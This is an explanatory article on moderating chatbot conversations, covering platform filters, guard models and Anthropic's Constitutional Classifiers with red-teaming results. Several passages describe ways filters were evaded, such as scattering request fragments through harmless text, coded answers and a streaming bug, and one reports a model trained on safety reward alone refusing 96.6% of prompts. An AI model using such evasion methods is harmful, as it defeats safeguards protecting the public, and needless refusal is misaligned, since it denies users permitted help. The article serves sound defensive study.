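# Can text moderation make large language models safe? What filters on chatbot conversations can and cannot do

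## How posts are moderated, and what changes when a model writes the text

Content moderation means deciding which material an online service will carry and acting on those decisions. It is about as old as online discussion. In *Algorithmic content moderation* (2020), Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach trace automatic filters back to USENET, an early network of discussion boards, where users fighting spam accidentally released one in 1993. Large platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and Reddit now run far bigger systems on user-posted content, meaning the text, images and video that people publish for others.

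A large language model is a program that has learned to write text from a very large amount of existing text, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini lets a person converse with one. The company that runs the chatbot, called its provider, also moderates text. It tries to keep the model from writing threats, sexual content involving children, help with weapons and anything else it forbids. Many of its methods come from the platforms, but here a program writes the text on request, for one reader, in a conversation that may run to hundreds of messages. How well the older methods can keep such conversations safe depends on why they worked for posts.

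### From upload to appeal

A platform's policy is its written rule on what people may not post. *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), which the UK communications regulator Ofcom wrote after two years of talks with six companies, describes how a typical platform enforces its policy. When a user uploads an item, software compares it with databases of known forbidden material and blocks it if it matches. Anything else goes live, usually within seconds. Classifiers, which are programs that score how likely a text is to break the policy, then flag suspect items, and users report them too. Human moderators review these items and remove the ones that break the policy. The person who posted can appeal, and a moderator then reviews the item again. Some companies run their classifiers before publication, and a few have staff check every item first, as the children's app Lego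 Life did.

The matching step relies on hashes, short strings of data that software computes from files and that serve as their fingerprints. A cryptographic hash changes completely when a single pixel changes, so a watermark or a crop would defeat it. Perceptual hashes suit moderation better because they record features such as corners and shapes and stay similar when someone edits the picture. Gorwa and colleagues give the example of the Christchurch mosque attack of March 2019. A few hundred people saw the attacker's live stream on Facebook, but some of them copied it, and in the first 24 hours people tried to upload versions of the video to Facebook at least 1.5 million times. Facebook's systems automatically blocked about 1.2 million of those attempts, but roughly 300,000 got through. Within hours, the company had also shared hashes of some 800 variants with other platforms.

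Matching cannot catch a comment that nobody has written before. The oldest tool for new text is a word list, which software uses to search each comment for banned terms. Users work out which terms are banned and write around them, the list goes out of date, and harmless words sometimes contain a banned string. Most recent systems therefore use classifiers trained on examples. According to Google's announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, people labelled hundreds of thousands of comments for a tool called Perspective, which scores a new comment by how similar it is to the ones they called toxic.

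To act on scores, someone must pick a threshold, the score above which the system flags or blocks text. In an invented example, a forum receives 1,000 comments in a day, 50 of which break its policy. The owner tries two thresholds on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden comments flagged, out of 50 | 40 | 47 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 94% |
| Permitted comments flagged, out of 950 | 19 | 95 |
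| False positive rate | 2% | 10% |
| Precision | 68% | 33% |

The catch rate is the share of forbidden texts that the system flags, and the false positive rate is the share of permitted texts that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are forbidden. Here it is 40 out of 59 at the higher threshold and 47 out of 142 at the lower one. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common forbidden texts are in the traffic (here 5%). Lowering the threshold catches seven more forbidden comments but also wrongly flags 76 more permitted ones. A better classifier reduces this tradeoff, but the owner still has to choose a threshold.

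Published figures for posts show how much these measures can differ. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at the end of June 2026 at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one in eleven or twelve enforcement actions hit something the rules allow. Yet Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals, for an earlier quarter, at less than 0.1% of everything people produced. Both figures can be true because nearly all content is permitted and Meta leaves nearly all of it alone. But people produce hundreds of billions of items in a quarter, so a rate close to 0.1% would still mean hundreds of millions of mistakes. Meta is also judging its own work in these figures. Meta's *Precision* explains that reviewers label a sample of the items on which the company acted. The catch rate can't be calculated from such a sample, which leaves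 out everything the system missed.

Human review takes time, and the queue is long. According to Ofcom, Meta orders its queue by how likely an item is to break the rules, how fast people are sharing it and how serious the harm would be. Suspect items may stay up while they wait, sometimes lower down in people's feeds. Platforms commonly remove spam without human involvement, but do so much less often for subjects that call for judgement. At Pinterest in the last quarter of 2022, fully automated tools made 99% of removals for spam and 3% of those for self-harm and harmful behaviour. Ofcom says platforms design the process to limit how many people view forbidden content, but it doesn't guarantee that nobody will see it.

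### What is different about a chatbot's answer

The aim of reducing the number of viewers already fits private messages badly. Ofcom, writing about dating sites and messaging apps, observes that this may be less relevant where a message has only one or a few recipients, and that such services rely more on warnings, filters on incoming messages and action against users. The point applies even more to a chatbot session, which is a whole conversation made of many exchanges (an exchange is one user message and the model's answer).

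People write posts for an audience, and platforms rely heavily on reports from strangers who are offended by them. In a chatbot session, the only audience is the user who asked, and that user may want the forbidden answer. Users might report a model that insults them, but they will not report one that has just given them instructions for a weapon. The provider therefore gets no reports from offended strangers unless an answer leaves the session. For example, OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* invites reports from people who come across a shared chat.

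The same privacy helps anyone who wants to get around the rules. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give an answer its provider forbids. Someone who posts abuse on a platform has to disguise it well enough to pass the filter but keep it clear enough for readers to understand, and those readers may report it. A person working on a jailbreak has no such readers, can try repeatedly, and sees immediately which attempt worked.

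A chatbot's answer also has no stored copy to match, because the model composes it afresh each time. Two people who ask for the same forbidden thing will get it in different words. Chatbot providers still use matching, but mainly on what users upload. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, sent 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matches and 2,018 from a classifier for unknown material. Both systems look for abuse images that users upload. To check the sentences the model writes, the provider has to rely on methods that judge new text.

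Timing changes as well. If 10,000 people would have seen a post and a moderator removes it after the first hundred, the platform has prevented 99% of the views. A chatbot's answer reaches its whole audience as soon as it appears on the screen, so deleting it a minute later can only stop it from being reread. Later review can still lead to a ban, a warning, or help for someone in danger, but to stop the text itself, a provider has to act before or while the model writes.

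An answer may also be hard to judge without the rest of the conversation. "Yes, double the amount is fine" could be about flour or sleeping pills. Comments on a platform depend on their threads too, but a model's answer is always a reply to what came before. Harmful content can also be split across several answers that each look ordinary.

But the provider has advantages that no platform has. On the platforms, strangers write the posts and copy them from site to site, as they did with the Christchurch video. When a provider runs its own model, every request and answer passes through that company. It can read the question before the model answers, hold the answer back while a classifier checks it, and compare both with the rest of the session and the account's history. It also controls the model itself. Gahntz (2023), in *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here*, points out that moderation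 can sit inside the model, in a filter around it or in limits on how people may use it. Facebook cannot train the people who post on it, but providers train their models to refuse certain requests, so much forbidden text is never written.

These advantages probably outweigh the losses for a user who did not seek harmful text, because the provider can train the model not to produce it and can check the answer before showing it. When a user does want harmful text, the human part of the old moderation process is lost, leaving only the model's training and any filters around it.

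### Old tools in a new place

Chatbot makers started with existing moderation methods. In December 2022, two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, *Breakthrough AI tools still rely on old-school moderation techniques* (Albergotti, 2022) reported that OpenAI was using its own staff and outsiders to monitor content, and that the new generative products still needed older automated software to scan them. Kevin Guo, the head of the moderation company Hive, told Albergotti that a conventional classifier had "dramatically outperformed" a generative model in Hive's own test. He also thought generative moderation would cost about 100 times as much as the 25 cents Hive charged per 1,000 items. Guo was selling the conventional product and relied on a single unpublished test, but his view was common at the time.

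Google's Jigsaw unit launched Perspective in 2017 to help news sites and forums moderate their comment sections. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering at Jigsaw, said in Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all used it on language models as well. Researchers at the Allen Institute and the University of Washington created the usual test. They gave a model the beginnings of sentences, chosen to provoke toxic completions, and used Perspective to score every completion. This gave them a measure of how prone the model was to toxic language.

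Developers also used Perspective to clean the text that models learn from, which could pass the tool's flaws on to the models. Vasserman gave the example of words such as "gay" and "Muslim", which appear so often in online abuse that a classifier may treat the words themselves as toxic. A developer who deletes everything with a high score may then end up with a model that can hardly discuss those groups. Alex Pasternack reported the same worry among researchers and at Jigsaw itself in a Fast Company article, which tedlistens summarised on Slashdot in *Google's Jigsaw Was Fighting Toxic Speech With AI*.

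Perspective API will end service on December 31, 2026, according to its operators' *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) describe the closure as the loss of a measurement tool that language model research had come to depend on.

The rest of the platform toolkit is still in use. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, lists classifiers, hash matching, blocklists, user reports, human review and appeals, nearly the whole sequence that Ofcom described for posts. It also lists a newer tool, using reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem before answering, to detect forbidden content. Guo's 2022 verdict no longer holds on the platforms either. On Facebook, the prevalence of adult nudity, a measure of how much of it people see, fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025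 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes the fall to language models closing gaps in its enforcement, but offers no comparison with what would have happened without them.

### The rules of 14 generative tools

The written rules carried over from platforms too. For *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (2025), Gao, Chen and colleagues collected the published policies of 14 American text and image generators, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Midjourney, in September and December 2024. They found relevant passages on 44 web pages and used a scheme from earlier research on platforms to sort them by what the company moderates, why, how, and who bears responsibility. At least two researchers coded each document.

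The prohibitions closely resembled those of online communities, covering harmful, deceptive, sexual or violent material and violations of other people's rights. The companies also scattered them over terms of service, usage policies and help pages, much as platforms do. The main novelty was that they governed the user's request as well as the resulting text. Gao and colleagues counted how many of the 14 published each kind of provision:

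| Provision in the published policy | Tools, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Ban on jailbreaking | 14 |
| Specific rules on what the tool may produce | 13 |
| Specific rules on what users may ask for | 10 |
| Automated detection | 7 |
| Human review | 5 |
| A way to report harmful output in general | 5 |
| A clear route of appeal outside the courts | 5 |

The policies are weakest in the last two rows. Platforms depend on user reports, but only five of these companies explained how to report anything other than copyright violations. Most of the appeals processes covered suspended accounts and offered no remedy for a blocked request or a deleted answer. In 12 of the 14 cases, the company held the user ultimately liable for the output. A published policy is only a partial guide to a product, since a company can have features that are not listed in its rules, and several companies may have rewritten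 their rules since 2024.

To learn how users experienced moderation, the team searched Reddit forums devoted to six of the tools. They kept 1,123 posts about the moderation of creative work, such as fiction and art, and analysed a random sample of 130, along with their 3,839 comments. Users of all six tools described plainly malicious requests that the system had blocked. Users of all six also objected that the filters ignored the purpose of a task, so that battle scenes counted as violence and romance as sexual content. Users of five tools reported wrongful blocks. One believed a portrait request had failed because it included the word "headshot". Users of five tools also complained about inconsistent decisions and about notices that didn't identify the rule they had broken. One person waited five months to recover an account.

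This evidence shows what kinds of failure occur, but it is a poor guide to how often they occur. The team searched for words such as "censor", "ban" and "refuse", which bring up complaints, and people who have obtained forbidden text have little reason to announce it. Many of the examples also concern pictures rather than text. Gao and colleagues note that some complaints about bland or relentlessly positive writing had less to do with filters than with how providers train their models. Controlling the speaker through training can therefore also cause over-blocking, which means refusing or stopping text that the policy permits.

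### Five measures and three routes

To ask whether moderation works as effectively on generated dialogue as on posts is to ask about several things at once, and a system can do well on one and badly on another. Five measures cover them:

- Harm caught is the share of forbidden text that the system stops. For a single classifier it is the catch rate.
- Permitted text spared is the share of allowed text that gets through untouched, which over-blocking reduces.
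- Resistance is how well the system holds up against people who try to get round it, including those who change their approach after each failure.
- Speed is how soon the system acts, and above all whether it acts before anyone has read the text.
- Recourse is what a person can do about a mistake: learn the reason, appeal, and have the decision reversed while it still matters.

Comparisons between platforms and chatbots need the most care on speed and recourse, because those words mean different things in the two settings. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time, while OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act* sets a target of ten business days for reviewing reports, appeals and complaints. That wait may be tolerable for someone whose post was deleted, but it is useless to a chatbot user who wanted an answer the same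 day. Anthropic reports 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for the first half of 2026. A little over one in ten appeals succeeded, but that rate can't be used to estimate how many bans were wrong, because appeals amounted to only about 3.5% of bans. The bans also cover every kind of breach, including use from countries where Anthropic offers no service.

All five measures also depend on how a person reaches the model, since a provider can inspect messages only where it runs the model. In a chat app, the provider runs the model behind its own website or phone app and decides what appears on the user's screen. Through an API (application programming interface), another developer's software sends text to the provider's model and receives the answers, which it can show to its own users or use in other ways. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's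 files, and anyone can download them and run the model without the developer's involvement.

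## How classifiers for prompts and answers work

The classifiers that providers use on chatbot conversations differ mainly in what they read. An input filter reads only the user's message, and an output filter reads only the model's answer. Other classifiers read both together or also read the written policy, and some read numbers from inside the model instead of its text. Reading more gives a classifier more information to use, but it usually takes more computing time while the user waits.

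### Fixed categories

The simplest classifiers score a piece of text on each of several categories that their developers chose in advance. One example is Google's Perspective, whose categories include toxicity, insult, threat, identity attack and profanity, according to *Google (Jigsaw - Perspective API)*, an entry in a directory of software vendors. OpenAI offers developers a similar service. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes its "omni-moderation" version, which builds on the GPT-4o model, accepts images as well as text, and returns a yes-or-no verdict and a confidence score for each category.

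Such a service is easy to add to a product, because the developer only sends text and compares the returned numbers with a threshold. Changing its categories is harder. If a school wants to ban gambling tips and the service has no category for them, someone must collect labelled examples and retrain the classifier. Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025), who built a moderation model for the games platform Roblox, add in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* that neither OpenAI's service nor Perspective suits long, complex conversations with language models.

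### Guard models

A guard model is a language model trained or instructed to classify prompts and answers. According to *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026), Meta's Llama Guard introduced the approach in 2023. It receives the text and a list of risk categories, then writes whether the text is safe and, if not, which category it falls under. Because it can read the user's question along with the answer, it can tell whether "double the amount" refers to flour or to sleeping pills.

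Qwen3Guard, from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, is a later example with open weights. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training), and coverage of 119 languages and dialects. The main version takes the conversation as input and labels the latest message or answer safe, controversial or unsafe. It also indicates the type of harm and, for an answer, whether the chatbot refused.

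The team trained this version on about 1.19 million examples, many of them generated by other language models. Some came in pairs, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake, so that the guard would not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of danger. Chatbots trained to refuse rarely produce unsafe answers, so the team generated those with models that lacked this training. It then set the labels by a vote among the outputs of several Qwen models.

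The "controversial" label deals with disagreement about the rules. The team trained one model to be strict and another to be lenient, and marked as controversial the examples on which they disagreed. An operator can then treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The choice has a large effect on F1, a common score that combines precision and catch rate and is high only when both are high:

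F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate / (precision + catch rate)

On Aegis, a set of test prompts with strict labels, the largest Qwen3Guard had an F1 score of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, whose labels are more permissive, it scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. An F1 score therefore partly measures whether a guard model and a test set follow the same policy. The team's headline average of 90.0 for English prompts uses the better mode for each test, but an operator has to choose a mode before seeing the results.

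With the same allowance, the largest Qwen3Guard averaged 83.9 on English answers. Llama Guard 3 scored 70.7 on those tests, and the newer and larger Llama Guard 4 scored 67.5. The Qwen Team ran these comparisons itself, and the older guards were trained on different policies.

Guard models that write out a verdict can be slow. Zaratiana and colleagues at Fastino Labs timed several guard models on one data-centre graphics processor. The largest Qwen3Guard took between 0.42 and 0.49 seconds per text, depending on length. Google's ShieldGemma has more than three times as many parameters but took 0.09 to 0.31 seconds, because its verdict is a single "yes" or "no". Fastino's own GLiGuard, which has 0.3 billion parameters and scores all its labels at once without writing anything, took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds.

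Zaratiana and colleagues report an average F1 on answers of 82.7 for GLiGuard, close to Qwen3Guard's 84.1. On XSTest, which includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, GLiGuard scored 74.3 and Qwen3Guard 92.1. GLiGuard's developers say they still need to make it less sensitive to harmless trigger words. GLiGuard interprets each word using the words before and after it, so to follow an answer as the model writes it, GLiGuard would have to start again from the beginning whenever the model added text.

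Guard models can also help train the chatbot itself. The Qwen Team rewarded a small model whenever Qwen3Guard classified its text as safe, then tested it on mostly harmful prompts. The share of answers that a different guard model classified as safe rose from 64.7% to 100%, but the trained model refused 96.6% of the time because its reward did not depend on helpfulness. When the team also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals, 98.1% of answers were safe and only 5.3% were refusals.

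### Rules supplied at run time

A guard model with fixed categories applies the same definition of "unsafe" in every product. Nandwana and colleagues point out that talk about dating may be fine in an app for adults but not in one for users under 18. Some newer classifiers therefore take the operator's written policy as part of their input, so the operator can change the rules by editing the policy.

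OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a reasoning model of this kind. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two open-weight versions, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, which work through the supplied policy before labelling the text. The model returns its reasoning with the label, and developers can set how much it reasons. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports that the model can classify single messages, answers or whole chats.

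Reasoning takes time. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model when a good, explainable label matters more than a quick answer, or when developers have too few examples to train a classifier for each risk. The smaller version fits on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory, as TechInformed reported, but the time and computing power it needs can make it impractical to run on everything. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that OpenAI devoted up to 16% of total computing power to safety reasoning in some recent launches.

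On OpenAI's internal test with multiple policies, the larger version reached 46.3% accuracy and GPT-5 reached 43.2%. OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on large sets of labelled examples can do better on some complex risks, so although a classifier that reads a policy is easier to change, it is not necessarily more accurate.

CoPE is smaller, with 9 billion parameters, and does no reasoning. It reads a policy and a text, then returns 1 if the policy covers the text and 0 if it doesn't. This takes less than 0.2 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained it on contradictory examples, in which the same text breaks one policy but not another. One hate speech policy might forbid subtle slights against many groups, while another forbids only threats against a few. The model can't label these examples correctly just by learning what hate speech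 usually looks like, because the correct label depends on the policy.

This method needs policies that people can apply consistently. To find ambiguous wording, the team had a language model paraphrase each draft policy, then used an automatic tool to label the same texts under both versions. People reviewed only the texts whose two labels differed and clarified the draft. They repeated this until the F1 score between the two sets of labels was above 0.9.

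On the team's own hate speech test, CoPE scored 91 and GPT-4o scored 87. On Ethos, a hate speech dataset from outside the project, both scored 84 and Llama Guard 3 scored 83. CoPE's score for harassment was only 73. The team tested it only in English and on separate pieces of content, so these results do not show how well it would follow a conversation. CoPE may also be too slow to filter text in real time. The paper says this requires a model that takes no more than 0.1 seconds, but gives CoPE's time only as under 0.2 seconds.

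The main practical benefit is that operators can respond quickly to a new kind of abuse. In *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, Willner (2026), who co-founded the company that develops CoPE, describes taking about an hour to build a classifier for requests to undress real people in photographs. He had not yet tried it on a second dataset. He also says that writing a clear policy is now the slowest part of the work.

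Roblox Guard takes a different approach to adaptability. Nandwana and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on more than 384,000 examples from several datasets and kept each dataset's categories, so the training covered different sets of rules. Language models labelled the examples that the team generated. The team used GPT-4o as a reference for label quality. It caught 90.4% of the violations that human experts had found but flagged 9.3% of permitted text. Labels of that quality save a great deal of human work, but a classifier trained on them can learn the labelling model's mistakes.

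### Training from a written constitution

Anthropic also starts from a written policy for its Constitutional Classifiers, but uses it mainly to produce training data. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) designed the first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, to stop universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that work on most forbidden questions in a domain. Someone without training who wants to make a chemical weapon would need reliable, detailed answers to many questions, so a trick that works only once is much less useful than a universal one.

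The policy, which Anthropic calls a constitution, lists forbidden and permitted subjects. For chemical weapons, it forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals and permits explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model not trained to refuse then writes questions on these subjects, along with harmful and harmless answers. The team translates and paraphrases these examples and disguises some of them with known jailbreak techniques. Another model generates new attacks, including ones spread over several messages. The team also adds harmless text from outside contractors to reduce false positives. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can revise the constitution and create new examples.

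The team used these examples to train an input filter and an output filter. The input filter reads the user's message before the model answers. The output filter scores the answer as the model writes it and stops it if the score passes a threshold. An attacker might ask the model to answer in code, so the team also trained the input filter to block messages that would make the answer unreadable on its own.

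Anthropic first tested a prototype by red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. It invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. After an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody had obtained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

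That prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. Anthropic then trained smaller classifiers, using a constitution for chemical weapons. In automated tests, the protected model refused more than 95% of the jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. The new classifiers raised refusals on Anthropic's live chat traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. However, the human red-teaming results are for the prototype, so the 2025 paper doesn't show that a single system both resisted human red-teamers and added few refusals.

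### Exchange classifier, cascade and probe

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from an Anthropic team, reported two ways around the older filters. An attacker could scatter pieces of a forbidden request through harmless material, so that the request never reached the input filter in one piece. An attacker could also have the model answer in coded language that made sense only alongside the user's message, which the output filter did not receive. Such disguises make the model's answers less accurate, though some reduce accuracy far less than others.

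The team replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the message that prompted it. It checks the message first, then checks the answer in small batches as the model writes it. Scattered pieces often become recognisable once the model starts putting them together. The team used its existing input classifier without special training and gave it the answer as well. Classification took about 50% more computation because a larger classifier now had to read the output.

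A two-stage cascade reduces the computation needed. A small classifier checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which decides whether to block them. The first stage can have a low threshold, since its false positives use some computing time but don't block anyone. But an attack that the first classifier misses never reaches the stronger one. In Anthropic's version, the first classifier used about a third as much computation as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the stronger classifier uses 1 unit of computation per exchange, the cascade uses about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units on average. The measured reduction was larger, a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier, because the team had also adopted newer models and made other engineering improvements.

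OpenAI also uses two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its first stage looks for sensitive topics such as biology, whereas Anthropic's looks for jailbreak attempts.

The production system replaces the lightweight first classifier with a probe. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which it uses to predict what comes next. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input instead of the text. Anthropic's probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results to get one number, called a logit. A standard formula, the sigmoid function, converts the logit into a probability. A logit of 0 means 50%, 3 means about 95%, and −3 means about 5%.

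The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little work. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a token is a word or part of a word). A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. But a probe requires access to the model's activations, so a developer who only receives text through an API cannot add one.

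On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe did almost as well as a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. In the production system, the probe runs on every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku-based classifier. For those exchanges, the final logit is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's. If the probe's logit is 2 and the classifier's is −1, the final logit is 0.65, which corresponds to a probability of about 66%.

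### Judging an unfinished answer

Most chatbots display an answer while the model is still writing it. A filter that checks only finished answers must either delay the whole answer or let the user read it before it is checked. Streaming classifiers avoid this by classifying each partial answer as the model writes.

Qwen3Guard has a streaming version that, according to *SalamahBench* (2026), checks all the text so far at each token and returns both a safety label and a type of harm. The Qwen Team reports only a modest loss of accuracy compared with the version that waits for the full answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) presents an open-weight guard that takes a short policy, the user's prompt and the answer as input. It gets a verdict for every partial answer from a single pass through a 0.8-billion-parameter model. The previous HaloGuard generated its label as text, which would have taken too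 much computation to repeat at every token.

Checking an answer more often creates more chances for a false positive, so an error that is rare at each token can be common across whole answers. *NExT-Guard* (2026) follows the usual rule for testing these systems, which counts an answer as flagged if the classifier reacts at any point. Suppose a classifier had a 0.01% chance of a false alarm at each token, independently of the others. It would wrongly stop about 9.5% of 1,000-token answers. The real figure would probably be lower because neighbouring scores are related.

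Training is difficult too, because the labels usually describe complete exchanges. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless introduction to chemistry, but only one goes on to give forbidden instructions. The introduction then appears in the training data once with the label "harmful" and once with the label "harmless". Sharma and colleagues described training a classifier to predict the final label at every token. With equal numbers of both kinds of answer, the best prediction during the shared introduction would be a 50% chance of the label "harmful", even though the introduction itself is harmless.

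Cunningham and colleagues made two changes when training the probe. They first smoothed the logits by averaging them over the last m tokens, with m set to 16. If z is the logit at each token, the smoothed logit s at position t is:

sₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / m

For example, if m is 4 and the logits are −3, −3, −3 and 5, the last one alone would mean a 99% probability of harm, but the average is −1, which means about 27%. A single odd word therefore has much less influence, while a run of suspicious words still produces a high score. In live use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it then has to store only one number.

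The second change concerns the loss, a number that training tries to reduce and that grows as predictions move away from the correct label. At each position, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. The softmax-weighted loss combines these values using weights that depend on the smoothed logits:

wₜ = exp(sₜ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

Total loss = Σₜ wₜ × (loss at position t)

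The sums run over all positions in the exchange. The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favour the highest logits, and Anthropic set it to 1. If an exchange has three positions, with smoothed logits of −3, −3 and 3, the first two get weights of about 0.25% each and the third gets about 99.5%.

| Way of combining the three positions | Loss if the exchange is harmful | Loss if the exchange is harmless |
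|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 2.05 | 1.05 |
| Softmax weights | 0.06 | 3.03 |

If the exchange is harmful, equal weights penalise the probe heavily for giving the harmless beginning a low score. The softmax weights give that part little influence and reward the probe for a high score when the harm appears. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at the end is a false alarm that would have stopped the answer, and the softmax weights penalise it almost three times as much as equal weights do.

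Both changes helped in Anthropic's tests on recorded attacks, and they worked best together. Using activations from every layer of the model also helped, bringing the share of successful attacks down to about 1.4%. Nobody had adapted these attacks to the probe, so a determined attacker may succeed much more often.

Stopping an answer also depends on ordinary software working properly. During the 2025 red-teaming, a bug let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter flagged an answer. One participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced the result to this bug.

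### Results of the red-teaming

To compare the older filters with the three newer systems, Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each of them. Participants had eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the maximum reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the round. Language models used answers from an unprotected model to write a rubric for each question, listing the details that a useful answer would contain. An attack succeeded on a question if its answer scored at least half as many points as the unprotected model's. The team counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

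The table shows the results, with 95% intervals calculated here from the published counts. Cost is relative to the older pair of filters.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Rate per 100,000 queries (95% interval) | Relative cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 (1.0–3.2) | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 (0.1–3.2) | 150% | 0.038% |
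| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 (0.3–2.1) | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 (0.01–2.8) | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The production system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single discovery. Under the Poisson distribution, a standard model for rare events, a test that would find λ vulnerabilities on average has an e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) chance of finding at most one. This chance falls to 2.5% when λ reaches about 5.6, so the true rate could plausibly be more than five times the observed one, which would put it above the older system's observed rate.

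If the production system and the older filters were equally vulnerable, and the 14 discoveries fell at random across their combined queries, the production system would have one or none about 15% of the time. The evidence for improvement is stronger for the newer systems as a group. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the older filters, a gap at least that large in their favour would arise by chance only about 4% to 5% of the time.

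These intervals probably understate the real uncertainty. The calculations treat queries as independent, although one skilled person may send thousands of related ones. The team also changed the payments and replaced four of the eight questions before testing the last two systems. The systems protected different Claude models, although the team does not expect this to have much affected its comparison of the exchange classifier with the older filters.

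The results for universal jailbreaks are also encouraging but limited. Four attacks on the older filters got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model, after an average of 27 hours of work. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, after 100 hours. Participants found no universal jailbreaks for the cascade or the production system. However, according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty programme therefore missed some attacks, and the lack of a universal jailbreak in the production system's test doesn't show that none exists.

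The evidence on cost is much clearer. The production system's classifiers cost 3.5% as much to run as the older pair, and less than a fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier. The system flagged about one query in 2,000, a refusal rate of 0.05%, during a month of shadow deployment, in which Anthropic had it score live traffic without blocking anything. This rate includes correct flags as well as mistakes, so it isn't a false positive rate, and interpreting it requires knowing how common forbidden requests are.

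How much the refusal rate improved depends on the comparison. The paper compares the new system's 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, a more than sevenfold reduction, but the 2025 figure comes from earlier classifiers for chemical weapons. The 2026 team's own version of the older two-filter design, with a newer constitution and thresholds, had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. The production system refuses about a third less than that version, and slightly more than the exchange classifier or the cascade did.

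Anthropic ran this bounty programme and designed the grading. According to the paper, the UK and US government AI institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI also red-teamed various versions of the system, but the published counts come from Anthropic's programme.

The results also cover only one narrow subject. Weapons questions suit this method unusually well because experts can specify which technical steps are dangerous, and answers can be checked for those steps with a rubric. Whether a message is harassment depends more on who is speaking, to whom and why. Chakrabarti and colleagues could not tell whether CoPE's low harassment score came from inconsistent data or from the difficulty of the subject. A constitution for harassment would probably face both problems, because the model generating the examples would first have to identify what counts as harassment.

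## Judging meaning when the wording is always new

A word list enforces rules about strings, which are sequences of characters. If a rule bans a certain word from comments, software can check it without error because the word is either there or it isn't. By contrast, Anthropic's constitution on chemical weapons forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals, however that help is worded, so applying this rule requires working out what a text means.

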